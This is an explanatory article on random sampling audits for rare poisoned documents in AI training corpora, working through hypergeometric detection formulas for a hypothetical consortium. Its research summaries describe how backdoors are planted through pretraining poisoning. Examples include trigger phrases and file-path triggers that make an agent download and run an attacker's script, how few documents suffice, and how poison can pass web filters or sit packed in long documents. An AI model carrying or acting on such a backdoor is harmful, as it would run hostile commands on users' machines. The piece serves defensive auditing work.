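# Random sampling audits for rare poisoned documents in AI training data

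## What is a sampling audit of training data, and what can it be asked to find?

In a sampling audit of training data, an auditor reads a random selection of the documents used to train an AI model and draws a conclusion about all of them. Financial auditors, factory inspectors and people who test buildings for contamination have used this method for decades. Training data is hard to audit this way because a collection can contain billions of documents, of which only a few hundred may be harmful.

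The need for an audit becomes pressing when several parties build a model together and do not fully trust one another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes one such scheme, a US-led partnership in which allied states would commit capital and work with chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers, perhaps on a computing cluster spread over several data centres. Suppose the members of a consortium like this also pool their text, including crawls of websites in their own languages, digitised archives and public records. The pooled documents are the corpus on which the consortium trains its model, and each state that supplies part of it is a contributor. One member worries that another has added poisoned documents. It will run the finished model in its own ministries and cannot make the other state prove its innocence, but it can ask for an independent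 auditor to inspect the text before training starts.

### What a poisoned document does

A language model learns most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict each next piece of text in a corpus from what came before. A document is one item in that corpus, such as a web page, a forum answer or a software manual. Developers usually select the data for later stages with some care, but they mostly collect pretraining text in bulk, and nobody reads more than a small fraction of it.

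NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, uses the term data poisoning for an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. In an audit, a poisoned document is one that somebody placed in the corpus to covertly change the model's behaviour. Often the attacker wants a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

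Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a simple backdoor. Each poisoned document contained a short stretch of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. (Models read text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones; 1,000 tokens of English make roughly 750 words.) Models trained on enough of these documents produced gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger and wrote normally otherwise.

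Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, targeted models that work as agents, running commands on a computer on the user's behalf. Their more effective documents read like ordinary technical prose, with no gibberish. For instance, a note accompanying a software change might mention in passing that a certain kind of file path calls for a certain command, which downloads and runs a script under the attacker's control. In the most successful version, the trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, so the victim's own machine would supply it without any help from the attacker.

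This second design is the more troubling one for a consortium. The experiment did not involve states, but by the same logic a contributor could pick a trigger that occurs on one other member's computers and hardly anywhere else. The design also makes blame harder to assign. Hu and colleagues had in mind an outsider who posts documents on the public web and waits for somebody to collect them, so a poisoned document in one state's contribution may not be that state's work.

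### Why testing the finished model may not reveal it

Instead of reading the text, developers can train the model and test it. They already do this with large sets of questions and tasks, and it works reasonably well for most faults. Souly and colleagues point out that it works badly for backdoors, because the behaviour shows only under very specific conditions that ordinary tests do not reproduce.

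Hu and colleagues tested how much poisoning shows in a model's ordinary behavior. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), some on poisoned text and some on clean text, and then gave them all the same clean later training. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard ability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned models issued the attacker's command in 0.0% of samples. The largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing the file-path trigger.

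These were small models, and the poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, far more than a few hundred documents would. But the tests found nothing because they did not include the trigger, and that problem has little to do with the size of the model or the amount of poison. A tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to guess it, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows a million billion different strings of just three tokens. Researchers are working on better ways to search a finished model for backdoors, and a consortium would be wise to use them as well. The documents, though, can be read before anyone has spent money on training.

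### Reading some of the text instead of all of it

*AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the board that oversees company auditors in the United States, defines audit sampling as applying an audit procedure to "less than 100 percent of the items" in a group to judge some characteristic of the group. An auditor may accept some uncertainty when examining every item would take too much time and money relative to the harm that a wrong conclusion would do. Otherwise, the auditor must examine every item.

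Reading every document in a large training corpus is impractical. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs about three minutes for a document of 1,000 tokens, so ten billion such documents would take 500 million hours, or about 250,000 working years. Software can process all of them, and any sensible consortium would first run automatic filters across the whole corpus. But filters mostly catch what somebody thought to look for, and Hu and colleagues note that their prose documents share no template that a defender could filter on. Careful reading, by a person or a strong language model, costs money for each document, so the budget determines how many documents can be read this way.

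GAO's *Using Statistical Sampling* (1992), a manual from the audit agency of the US Congress, distinguishes three ways to choose which items to inspect. A census covers every item, a judgment sample contains items the auditor picks, and a statistical sample contains items picked by chance. Chance here means a random procedure that gives every item a known, nonzero probability of selection. The manual's example of a bad sample is an inspector who checks the poison gas shells stored nearest the entrance to the bunker. FRC, the British audit regulator, uses a definition that also requires every item to have a chance of selection. This requirement also helps against an adversary, since a contributor who can guess where the auditor will look can put the poison somewhere else. In the simplest design, every document has the same chance of selection. The sample size, n, is the number of documents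 the auditor draws, and the sampling fraction, f = n/N, is their share of the N documents in the corpus.

A sampling audit's key figure is its detection probability, P, the chance that the audit finds at least one poisoned document if K of them are present. *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, guidance from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, applies the same idea to swabbing rooms for contamination. It divides a room into equal squares and calculates how many an inspector must swab at random to have, say, a 95% chance of hitting a contaminated one if 1% of them are contaminated. The laboratory notes that the method applies to any finite population of items, and the documents in a corpus are such a population.

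A detection probability of 95% means that the audit has a 95% chance of finding poison if the corpus contains it. A corpus that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being free of poison, because that also depends on how likely the poisoning was in the first place.

PNNL also assumes that the inspector classifies every sample correctly. Accountants are more cautious. PCAOB distinguishes sampling risk, the chance that the selected items give a misleading picture of the whole, from nonsampling risk, which includes the chance that an auditor looks at a false entry and fails to recognise it. Both apply to poisoned documents, and nonsampling risk may well be serious when the poison reads like a routine technical note. It is easier to start with sampling risk and assume for now that reviewers recognise every poisoned document they read.

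### Estimating a rate and finding a case

An auditor can put two quite different questions to a sample, and they call for different designs.

One question a sampling audit can answer is how common a fault is. GAO gives the example of a supply depot that received 12,000 requisitions in a year and could not fill some of them because the item was out of stock. Evaluators draw 100 requisitions at random and find 36 unfilled. Their best estimate is that 36% of all requisitions, or 4,320, went unfilled, with a margin of plus or minus 1,204 requisitions at the 95% confidence level. If they enlarge the sample to 529, the margin shrinks to 496. The fault is common enough that even a modest sample contains plenty of examples, so the evaluators only need to decide how precise an estimate they want.

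The other question is whether a rare fault is present at all. GAO calls the technique for answering it discovery sampling and recommends it for such things as fraud. The auditor chooses a rate of fraud that would be intolerable and the probability that the sample should contain at least one case if the rate is that high. Those two choices and the population size determine the sample size. For 500 items and an intolerable rate of 1%, which is five bad items, a 95% chance of catching at least one requires a sample of 225. That is nearly half the population, whereas the depot's evaluators got a usable estimate from less than 1% of theirs.

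In discovery sampling, the auditor reads until the first bad item turns up or the sample runs out, and a single find can justify extending the review to everything. This does not usually produce an estimate of how common the fault is, but it gives the worried member state the kind of answer it needs. That state cares little whether the corpus holds 200 poisoned documents or 300. One document that ties an odd trigger to a hostile command would be reason enough to stop and go through that contributor's text.

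Ordinary auditing methods need adjustment when the fault is rare. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% rate of departures from a control examines 60 items and finds none. The board considers the remaining risk acceptably low, and the arithmetic supports this judgment. If one item in twenty were faulty, 60 random draws would all come up clean a little under 5% of the time. Sixty items are enough in this case because the fault the auditor wants to rule out is common.

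### A corpus of 10 billion documents

As an example of a rare fault, suppose a consortium of five contributors has a corpus of N = 10 billion documents, averaging 1,000 tokens each, or 10 trillion tokens in all. One contributor has placed K = 250 poisoned documents among its own. The auditor does not know which contributor did this, or whether the corpus contains any poisoned documents.

| Contributor | Documents supplied | Share of the corpus |
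|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 billion | 50% |
| B | 2.5 billion | 25% |
| C | 1.5 billion | 15% |
| D | 0.8 billion | 8% |
| E | 0.2 billion | 2% |

The example is hypothetical. The figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, who found that 250 poisoned documents could backdoor every size of model they tried. The other figures are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The poisoned documents in their study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to about 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of three novels. By the same measure, the whole corpus is as long as 75 million novels.

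The odds below are calculated assuming that the auditor has a complete list of the documents and can open any of them, that the consortium will train on the same text that is listed, that poisoned documents show no outward sign of poisoning, and that the reviewer recognises one on reading it. Any of these assumptions could fail in a real audit, so the odds are closer to a best case than to a forecast.

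Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 documents at random, which would take one person about 50 hours to read. Each document has a 250 in 10 billion chance of being poisoned, or 1 in 40 million. The chance that the sample contains a poisoned document is almost 1,000 times higher, about 1 in 40,000, or 0.0025%. An auditor who drew 1,000 new documents every working day would take 160 years, on average, to draw a poisoned one.

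The same sample would be excellent for finding a common defect. If 1% of the corpus were defective, a sample of 1,000 random documents would miss the defect entirely in only about one audit in 23,000. To estimate a rate, as GAO's evaluators did at the depot, an auditor would have to read 400 million documents to expect even ten poisoned ones, and ten would give only a rough estimate of the rate of poisoning.

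While the chance of drawing a poisoned document is this small, it grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. It is about 1 in 400 for a sample of 100,000 documents and about 1 in 40 for a million, which would take people some 25 working years to read.

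## How many poisoned documents should the auditor plan for, and among how many?

The 1 in 40,000 chance that a sample of 1,000 documents includes a poisoned one depends on K = 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of N = 10 billion. Halving the number of poisoned documents or doubling the size of the corpus would halve the chance. The auditor can count N, but only the attacker knows K, so the auditor has to pick a value to plan for.

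The auditor should plan for the smallest number of poisoned documents that could backdoor the model, which is the equivalent of GAO's intolerable rate of fraud. The same audit is more likely to detect any larger number. If the auditor plans for 250 and the attacker has planted 2,500, a small sample is about ten times as likely to include a poisoned document as it would be with 250. Researchers sharply revised their estimate of the smallest sufficient number in 2025.

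### From a percentage to a count

Earlier work gave the attacker a fixed share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and let the attacker control 0.1% of them. They tried four attacks, then trained the models further to act as polite assistants. Three attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards, but the fourth, which was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not. The simplest attack, which makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger, still worked when they reduced the poison to 0.001% of tokens.

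If attackers really needed to poison 0.1% of the corpus, the audit would be easy. In the running example, that is 10 million documents, or one in every thousand, so a random sample of a few thousand would almost certainly include one. The size of the corpus would hardly matter, because the number of poisoned documents would grow in proportion to it.

Souly and colleagues tested whether the share of poisoned documents is the right thing to measure. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a fixed amount of computation efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations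 three times from different random starting points, for 72 models in total.

The backdoor was scored by how much the perplexity of the model's output rose when the trigger appeared. Perplexity is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it, and a rise of 50 already means visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at the end of training for every size of model. The attack also worked at every size with 500 documents, and it failed at every size with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this made no clear difference. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

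The backdoor can start working before a model has seen 250 poisoned documents. Anthropic, the AI developer that ran the study with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published curves that track the backdoor's effect against the number of poisoned documents the model has seen so far. The gibberish starts after roughly 100 to 125 documents in the two largest models, and after about 150 to 250 in the smallest. The backdoor never took hold in the runs with only 100 documents, but the larger models may have been close.

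The older results also fit this picture. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their experiment could not show whether an attack needs a fixed share of poisoned data or a fixed amount. Their simplest attack worked with 1 million poisoned tokens and had no clear effect with 100,000. The attack by Souly and colleagues worked with 420,000 tokens (250 documents) and failed with about 170,000 (100 documents). Both sets of results are consistent with a threshold of a few hundred thousand tokens.

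If the attacker needs a fixed number of documents regardless of corpus size, each doubling of the corpus halves the fraction of documents that are poisoned, so the auditor has to double the sample to keep the same chance of finding one.

### Smaller counts in fine-tuning

Developers follow pretraining with fine-tuning, a much shorter stage in which the model trains on selected examples of the behaviour they want. Souly and colleagues also tested poisoning at this stage, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. An equation they fitted to these runs implies that attacking a dataset a hundred times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples, though they warn that other equations could fit about as well. The number needed also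 depended on the training settings. In sets of 1,000 examples, it ranged from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model.

A later fine-tuning experiment, in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), suggests that the effect of poisoning depends on more than the number of poisoned examples. The poisoned examples taught a model to answer somebody called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones were enough and 400 were not. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples with no clean ones had no effect, while 2,500 mixed into 97,500 clean examples produced the German replies 92% of the time, in a single run. When there were few poisoned examples, too much clean data weakened the effect again. So clean data can strengthen or weaken the effect, at least in this set-up. Still, the threshold of 400 to 500 is close to the one for pretraining.

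A consortium has less need to sample during fine-tuning, because a modest team could read every example. At three minutes each, 100,000 examples would take one person about two and a half working years. The low counts from fine-tuning are useful mainly as a lower bound, in case poisoning a very large model during pretraining takes fewer documents than anyone has yet observed.

### Backdoors that do real damage

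A member state would worry more about a model that runs an attacker's command on a ministry's computer than about one that produces gibberish on cue. But the evidence that a small number of poisoned documents is enough is much weaker for running commands than for producing gibberish.

Hu and colleagues reported a 92.7% success rate for their 4-billion-parameter model when it had 32 attempts at each prompt, and 50.9% on a single attempt. Poison made up 0.1% of the 100-billion-token corpus, which works out to about 500,000 poisoned documents.

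They tried smaller amounts mostly with a weaker variant, in which the trigger is a rare string of characters instead of an ordinary file path. They ran each of these settings only once:

| Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

Hu and colleagues attribute the reversal in the last two rows to noise, which seems right. The 1.4% success rate is small, but the rate was zero without the trigger. On a single attempt, the 1.4% comes to about one in 1,400, so an agent that met the trigger a thousand times a day would run the command every day or two. With 250 documents, the success rate was 0.0% in all five runs, which covered three model sizes and both kinds of trigger.

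This might mean that 250 documents are harmless when the attacker wants something more ambitious than gibberish, but the two experiments are hard to compare. The later study's poisoned documents were about 200 tokens each by its own figures, against 1,680 in the earlier study by Souly and colleagues. Its 250 documents therefore held only about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the earlier study's 420,000. Its 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, close to the earlier total, and did leave a faint trace in the largest model. The later study also measured success after all the clean follow-up training, whereas the earlier one measured it straight after pretraining.

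Model size also matters. With the same corpus and poison, the file-path trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues note that frontier models are orders of magnitude larger than theirs and expect them to be at least as vulnerable, though they could not afford to check. If they are right, a number of poisoned documents too small to compromise a 4-billion-parameter model could still compromise the model a consortium builds.

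The best evidence that a fixed count carries over to another behaviour comes from an experiment in which Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German. They took copies of the model after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean training text, and trained each copy on batches made up entirely of poison. About four batches were enough in every case. At 1,024 sequences per batch, that is about 4,000 poisoned sequences, far more than 250. Bunching the poison together raises the number needed, so the number is probably lower when poison is scattered through a corpus. The result supports a fixed count for each behaviour, but doesn't show that the count is the same for every behaviour. Anthropic makes the same reservation, and adds that earlier work had found backdoors in code and attacks on safety training harder to achieve than gibberish.

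### Whether later training washes the poison out

Clean training removes some of the effect of poisoning, which gives an auditor some reason to plan for a larger K. When Souly and colleagues kept training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. In another test, 100 corrective examples were enough to bring the backdoor's success rate below 30% in a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo. Corrective training brought the rate almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

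Those corrective examples were German questions with English answers, though, so they trained directly against the hidden behaviour. A consortium that does not know what the backdoor does cannot write such examples. With the ordinary follow-up training that Hu and colleagues used, the strongest backdoor stood at 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. Three of the four attacks in the 2024 study also survived, often in weaker form. The auditor would be unwise to rely on follow-up training to remove a backdoor.

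### Poison from outside and poison from a member

An outsider who wants 250 documents in the corpus has to plant many more. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would reach a training corpus. They scanned about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive from which most open corpora draw, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then simulated the remaining steps by replacing real comments with poisoned text in the archived copies. The poisoned text survived the conversion from web page to plain text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers had used for Dolma 3, a recent open corpus.

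Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that any page the attacker tries, including the many with nowhere to comment, will add a poisoned document to the training data. Getting 250 documents in would therefore mean trying about 190,000 pages. A comment already in place has only the last two steps left, and its chance is about 4%. Most of the loss has little to do with the poison, since only 7.2% of pages with their natural comments passed the same filters. The estimate comes from a simulation with a single set of filters, and Graf and colleagues acknowledge that it may overstate how many sites would accept automated comments.

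A contributor that hands over its data directly does not have to find pages that accept comments or hope that a crawler visits them. Its documents still have to pass any filters the consortium applies to the pooled corpus, but a member will normally know what those filters are, having helped to choose them. For planning purposes, the auditor should assume that every document a dishonest member plants will arrive, so a member that wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus needs to plant only about 250.

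The outsider still matters to a consortium, partly because some members may contribute data that is easier to target. Graf and colleagues suggest that poison may be easier to concentrate in languages with less text on the web. In the running example, contributor E supplies only 200 million documents. If those are mostly web pages in one such language, an outsider could target them specifically.

### How large the corpus is

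DCLM-Baseline, a filtered collection of web pages released in 2024, has about 4 trillion tokens in 3 billion documents by its makers' count, or some 1,300 tokens each. FineWeb, the web collection that Hu and colleagues used for their clean text, has about 15 trillion tokens. At 1,000 tokens a document, that would be 15 billion documents, and the real count is probably higher because many web pages are shorter.

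Dolma 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, has about 9 trillion tokens. Graf and colleagues note that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of its documents. The English Wikipedia has around 7 million articles, so if the corpus holds one document per article, it has roughly 10 billion documents, averaging about 900 tokens each.

The running example, with 10 billion documents and 10 trillion tokens, is therefore an ordinary size for a large open corpus. Poisoning 250 documents would affect one in 40 million in the example, one in 12 million in DCLM-Baseline, and one in 60 million or more in FineWeb. Companies that build frontier models rarely publish the size of their corpora, and theirs may well be bigger.

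N should count only the documents the model will train on. The DCLM baseline set, for example, contains less than 2% of the 240 trillion tokens in its original pool. An auditor who sampled a raw pool like that would spend nearly all of the budget on pages that never reach training.

A more serious difficulty is that this corpus is much larger than the ones in the experiments. Ten trillion tokens is 38 times the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used, and by their rule of 20 tokens per parameter it would suit a model of 500 billion parameters. Applying their figure of 250 documents here assumes that a pattern that held over a 43-fold range of corpus sizes continues for another 38-fold. The fine-tuning results suggest that the threshold rises very slowly with more data, while the results on model size suggest that larger models learn a backdoor more readily, which would lower it. Nobody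 has published a test at this scale.

### Choosing a value for K

For the running example, 250 is still the sensible central value. It is the smallest number that has worked in pretraining, and it worked at every size tested. It may be too strict for complicated behaviours, but a member that relaxed it to 2,500 because of a few null results in small models would be taking a real risk to make its sample ten times smaller.

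There is a decent case for also calculating the odds for 100 poisoned documents. The larger models began to respond at about that number, and developers sometimes show a model favoured sources more than once, as Zhang and colleagues say often happens with Wikipedia. If repeated readings count for as much as fresh documents, which these pretraining experiments did not test, 100 poisoned documents in a favoured source could have the same effect as several hundred. Planning for 100 means reading about two and a half times as many documents as planning for 250.

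The table gives the density of each value in a corpus of 10 billion documents. The experiments in the last row measured poison as a share of tokens, so the share of documents that were poisoned may have been somewhat different.

| K | Density in the running example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 200 million | Fine-tuning only. Souly and colleagues passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples. Their pretraining runs failed with twice as many. |
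| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Failed in pretraining at every size of model, but the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models in Anthropic's curves began to respond after 100 to 125 documents. |
| 250 | 1 in 40 million | Produced gibberish on cue at every size up to 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues got 0.0% in five runs with a backdoor that runs commands, using much shorter documents. |
| 500 | 1 in 20 million | Produced gibberish at every size, with closer agreement between sizes than 250. Also enough in the fine-tuning runs of *Homeopathic Learning*, where 400 was not. |
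| 2,500 | 1 in 4 million | Hu and colleagues got the command on 1.4% of prompts in one run with a 4-billion-parameter model, and on 0.1% or fewer in three runs with smaller models. |
| 10 million (0.1%) | 1 in 1,000 | Three of four attacks persisted for Zhang and colleagues. Hu and colleagues reached 92.7% with their stronger variant. |

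## How many documents must be inspected under uniform random sampling?

In the running example, an auditor must read about 119 million randomly chosen documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. That is 1.19% of the corpus, and at three minutes a document it would take one person about 3,000 working years. The same calculation works for any corpus size, number of poisoned documents or confidence level. It assumes that the reviewer recognises every poisoned document they read.

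The estimates so far multiply the sample size by the fraction of documents that are poisoned, 1 in 40 million. This works for small samples but overstates the chance of detection for large ones. At 40 million documents it gives 100%, but the true chance is 63%. A sample of that size contains one poisoned document on average, but some samples contain two or more, and more than a third contain none.

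### Deriving the detection probability

The chance of catching at least one bad item is easier to calculate from the chance of missing them all. GAO's example of discovery sampling had 500 items, five of them bad, and a sample of 225, which leaves 275 items unread. The chance that the first bad item is unread is 275 in 500, or 55%. If it is, 274 unread places remain among the other 499 items, so the chance that the second is also unread is 54.9%. Continuing in the same way, the chances for the remaining three are 54.8%, 54.7% and 54.6%. Multiplying all five gives a 4.95% chance of missing every bad item, so the sample catches at least one 95.05% of the time. A sample of 224 would miss them all 5.04% of the time, just over the 5% limit, so GAO's answer is 225.

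For a corpus of N documents with K poisoned and n read, the chance of a miss is a product of K such fractions:

(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − K + 1)/(N − K + 1)

Textbooks usually reach the same number by counting samples. Write C(a, b) for the number of different ways to choose b things from a. The auditor could draw C(N, n) different samples, all equally likely, and C(N − K, n) of them contain only clean documents. The detection probability is therefore

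P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

This is the hypergeometric model, which describes drawing items from a finite pile without putting any back. PNNL notes that the same model underlies compliance sampling and "accept on zero" inspection, in which an inspector passes a batch only if the sample contains no defects.

Accountants attempted this kind of calculation early. Until about 1900, many audits covered every transaction, but as companies grew, auditors began testing only a selection. According to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, from National Academies Press, auditors knew the merits of random sampling by 1933, and Lewis Carman's *The Efficacy of Tests*, published that year, was the first attempt in print to calculate an auditor's sampling risk.

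### Two shorter formulas

With 10 billion documents, the fractions in the product are almost identical. Suppose the auditor reads 100 million documents, so that the sampling fraction f is 1%. The first poisoned document escapes with a chance of 0.99, and the chance for the 250th differs from that by less than one part in a billion. Treating all of them as 1 − f gives what can be called the power formula:

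P ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^K

Here 0.99 multiplied by itself 250 times is 0.081, so the audit misses 8.1% of the time and succeeds 91.9% of the time.

The power formula is also exact for an audit that selects each document independently with probability f. The sample size then varies between audits, but in the running example it would usually be within about 20,000 of the planned 119 million. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) offers both this method and fixed-size sampling.

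When f is small, 1 − f is very close to e^(−f), where e is the constant 2.718. Substituting this gives the exponential formula:

P ≈ 1 − e^(−nK/N)

nK/N is the average number of poisoned documents in a sample of n documents. This average must be 2.3 for a 90% chance of drawing at least one poisoned document, 3.0 for a 95% chance and 4.6 for a 99% chance.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, apply the exact formula and both short ones to a related problem. Their client pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model and wants evidence that the company did what it promised. The system divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps, and the client has a random selection of blocks recomputed inside secure hardware. If the company tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, a client that checks ten has about a 65% chance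 of catching it. Because the client samples pieces of computation rather than training documents, a company that trained honestly on poisoned text would pass.

The short formulas go wrong in small populations, as these comparisons show:

| Population | Bad items | Items inspected | Exact | Power formula | Exponential formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items | 50 | 1 | 50.0% | 39.5% | 39.3% |
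| 500 items (GAO's example) | 5 | 225 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 89.5% |
| 1,000 blocks of computation | 100 | 10 | 65.3% | 63.4% | 63.2% |
| 10 billion documents | 250 | 119.1 million | 95.0% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| 10 billion documents | 1 | 9.5 billion | 95.0% | 95.0% | 61.3% |

The case in the top row comes from Karamuk and colleagues. Drawing exactly one item from a population that is half bad finds a bad one half the time. Selecting each item independently with a probability of 1% does worse, because more than a third of such audits select nothing.

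The power formula is accurate when the bad items are a small part of the population. The exponential formula also requires the sample to be a small part of the population. For example, by the exponential formula, an auditor looking for a single document in a corpus of 10 billion would need to read 30 billion documents. Both formulas underestimate the probability of detection, so an auditor who relies on them reads more documents than necessary.

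In the running example, the choice of formula hardly matters. The exact sample size is about 119 million documents, which the power formula overshoots by one or two documents and the exponential formula by about 700,000, or 0.6%.

### Solving for the sample

To find the sample for a chosen level of confidence, set the chance of a miss, (1 − f)^K, equal to 1 − P and take the K-th root of both sides:

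f = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/K)

For P = 95% and K = 250, the 250th root of 0.05 is 0.98809, so f is 1.191%. Other levels of confidence, still with 250 poisoned documents among 10 billion, need these samples:

| Detection probability | Share of the corpus | Documents to read |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.042% | 4.2 million |
| 50% | 0.277% | 27.7 million |
| 90% | 0.917% | 91.7 million |
| 95% | 1.19% | 119 million |
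| 99% | 1.83% | 183 million |
| 99.9% | 2.73% | 273 million |

Reading about 28 million documents gives an even chance of finding a poisoned one, and each further 28 million or so halves the remaining chance of a miss. Cutting that chance tenfold takes about 90 million more documents, whether the auditor is going from 90% to 99% confidence or from 99% to 99.9%. Certainty is impractical because it would require reading 9,999,999,751 documents, one more than the number of clean ones.

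Nuclear inspectors have worked with this formula for more than forty years. In a manual for checking that nobody has diverted nuclear material, IAEA (1982), the UN's nuclear watchdog, gives the number of items to verify as

n = N(1 − β^(x/M))

where β is the acceptable chance of a miss, M is the amount of material whose loss the inspector must be able to detect, and x is the amount in an average item. Since M/x is the number of items that would have to be missing or falsified, it plays the part of K, and the two formulas are the same. The manual's example is a fuel plant with 12,000 items of 20 kilograms of uranium each. To hide the loss of 1,500 kilograms, somebody would have to falsify 75 items. With β at 5%, the inspector has to check 470.

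IAEA also gives a closer approximation for cases where the falsified items are not a negligible share of the total. In the notation used here, it replaces N in the formula with N − (K − 1)/2. This lowers the required sample from 470 to 469 for the fuel plant, and from 48 to 46 for a smaller store in the manual that has 360 items of plutonium powder, about 21 of them falsified.

IAEA statisticians Krieger and Burr later found, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, that the simple formula gives either the exact sample size or one to three items more in every case relevant to nuclear inspections. They recommend the exact calculation where samples are expensive.

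The number of extra inspections stays this small however large the population is. The simple formula and the closer one differ by f(K − 1)/2 items, which is at most about 1.5 at 95% confidence and 2.3 at 99%. Rounding up to a whole number accounts for the rest. Two extra items might matter in an inspection of 48, but not in an audit of 119 million documents.

### When the number of poisoned documents is different

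The sample depends heavily on K. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, the formula gives these results:

| Poisoned documents (K) | Sample for a 50% chance | Sample for a 95% chance | Share of the corpus for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 billion | 9.5 billion | 95% |
| 50 | 138 million | 582 million | 5.82% |
| 100 | 69 million | 295 million | 2.95% |
| 250 | 27.7 million | 119 million | 1.19% |
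| 500 | 13.9 million | 59.7 million | 0.60% |
| 2,500 | 2.8 million | 12 million | 0.12% |
| 10 million | 693 | 2,995 | 0.00003% |

The chance of finding a single poisoned document equals the share of the corpus that the auditor reads. A random sampling audit therefore offers little protection against an attack that needs only a handful of documents. According to Karamuk and colleagues, a spot check of one item in ten finds at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time, but finds a lone bad item only 10% of the time.

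An audit can still find poisoned documents if the auditor guesses K wrongly. Suppose the auditor plans for 250 poisoned documents and reads 119 million documents. If the attacker planted only 100, the audit has a 70% chance of finding at least one, and with 50 the chance is 45%. If the attacker planted 500, the chance is 99.75%. The attacker therefore has good reason to plant as few documents as the attack needs. Jin and colleagues make the same point about a dishonest cloud provider, whose best strategy under random checks is to tamper with as few blocks as possible.

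In the nuclear formula, a thief who needs 1,500 kilograms must steal from 75 containers if each holds 20 kilograms, but only 15 if each holds 100 kilograms. Similarly, a backdoor may require a certain amount of poisoned text rather than a certain number of poisoned documents, and the pretraining results are consistent with either. If so, an attacker could pack 420,000 poisoned tokens into 25 documents of 16,800 tokens each, and an auditor would have to read 11.3% of the corpus for a 95% chance of finding one. No published pretraining experiment has tried this, and 25 long documents might well be less effective than 250 short ones. The auditor can remove most of the attacker's advantage by cutting long documents into passages of similar length and sampling the passages. At 1,680 tokens a passage, the 25 documents become 250 passages, and the auditor needs to read only about 1.19% of the text.

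### A fixed share or a fixed number

The usual advice that population size hardly matters in sampling is correct when the fault affects a fixed share of the items. It seems to contradict everything above because the share is not fixed there.

Food inspection is a simple case. FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a table from the US meat and poultry inspectorate, uses the formula p = 1 − (1 − v)^n, where p is the chance of finding at least one violation, v is the share of products in violation and n is the number of samples. The formula does not include population size. A 95% chance of finding a violation takes 299 samples if 1% of products are in violation and 2,995 if 0.1% are.

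The formula assumes that each document is drawn from the full corpus, including documents already inspected. NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling*, a manual for plant-health inspectors in North America, advises switching to the hypergeometric model, which accounts for items already drawn, once the sample exceeds about 5% of the lot, because it then allows a smaller sample for the same confidence.

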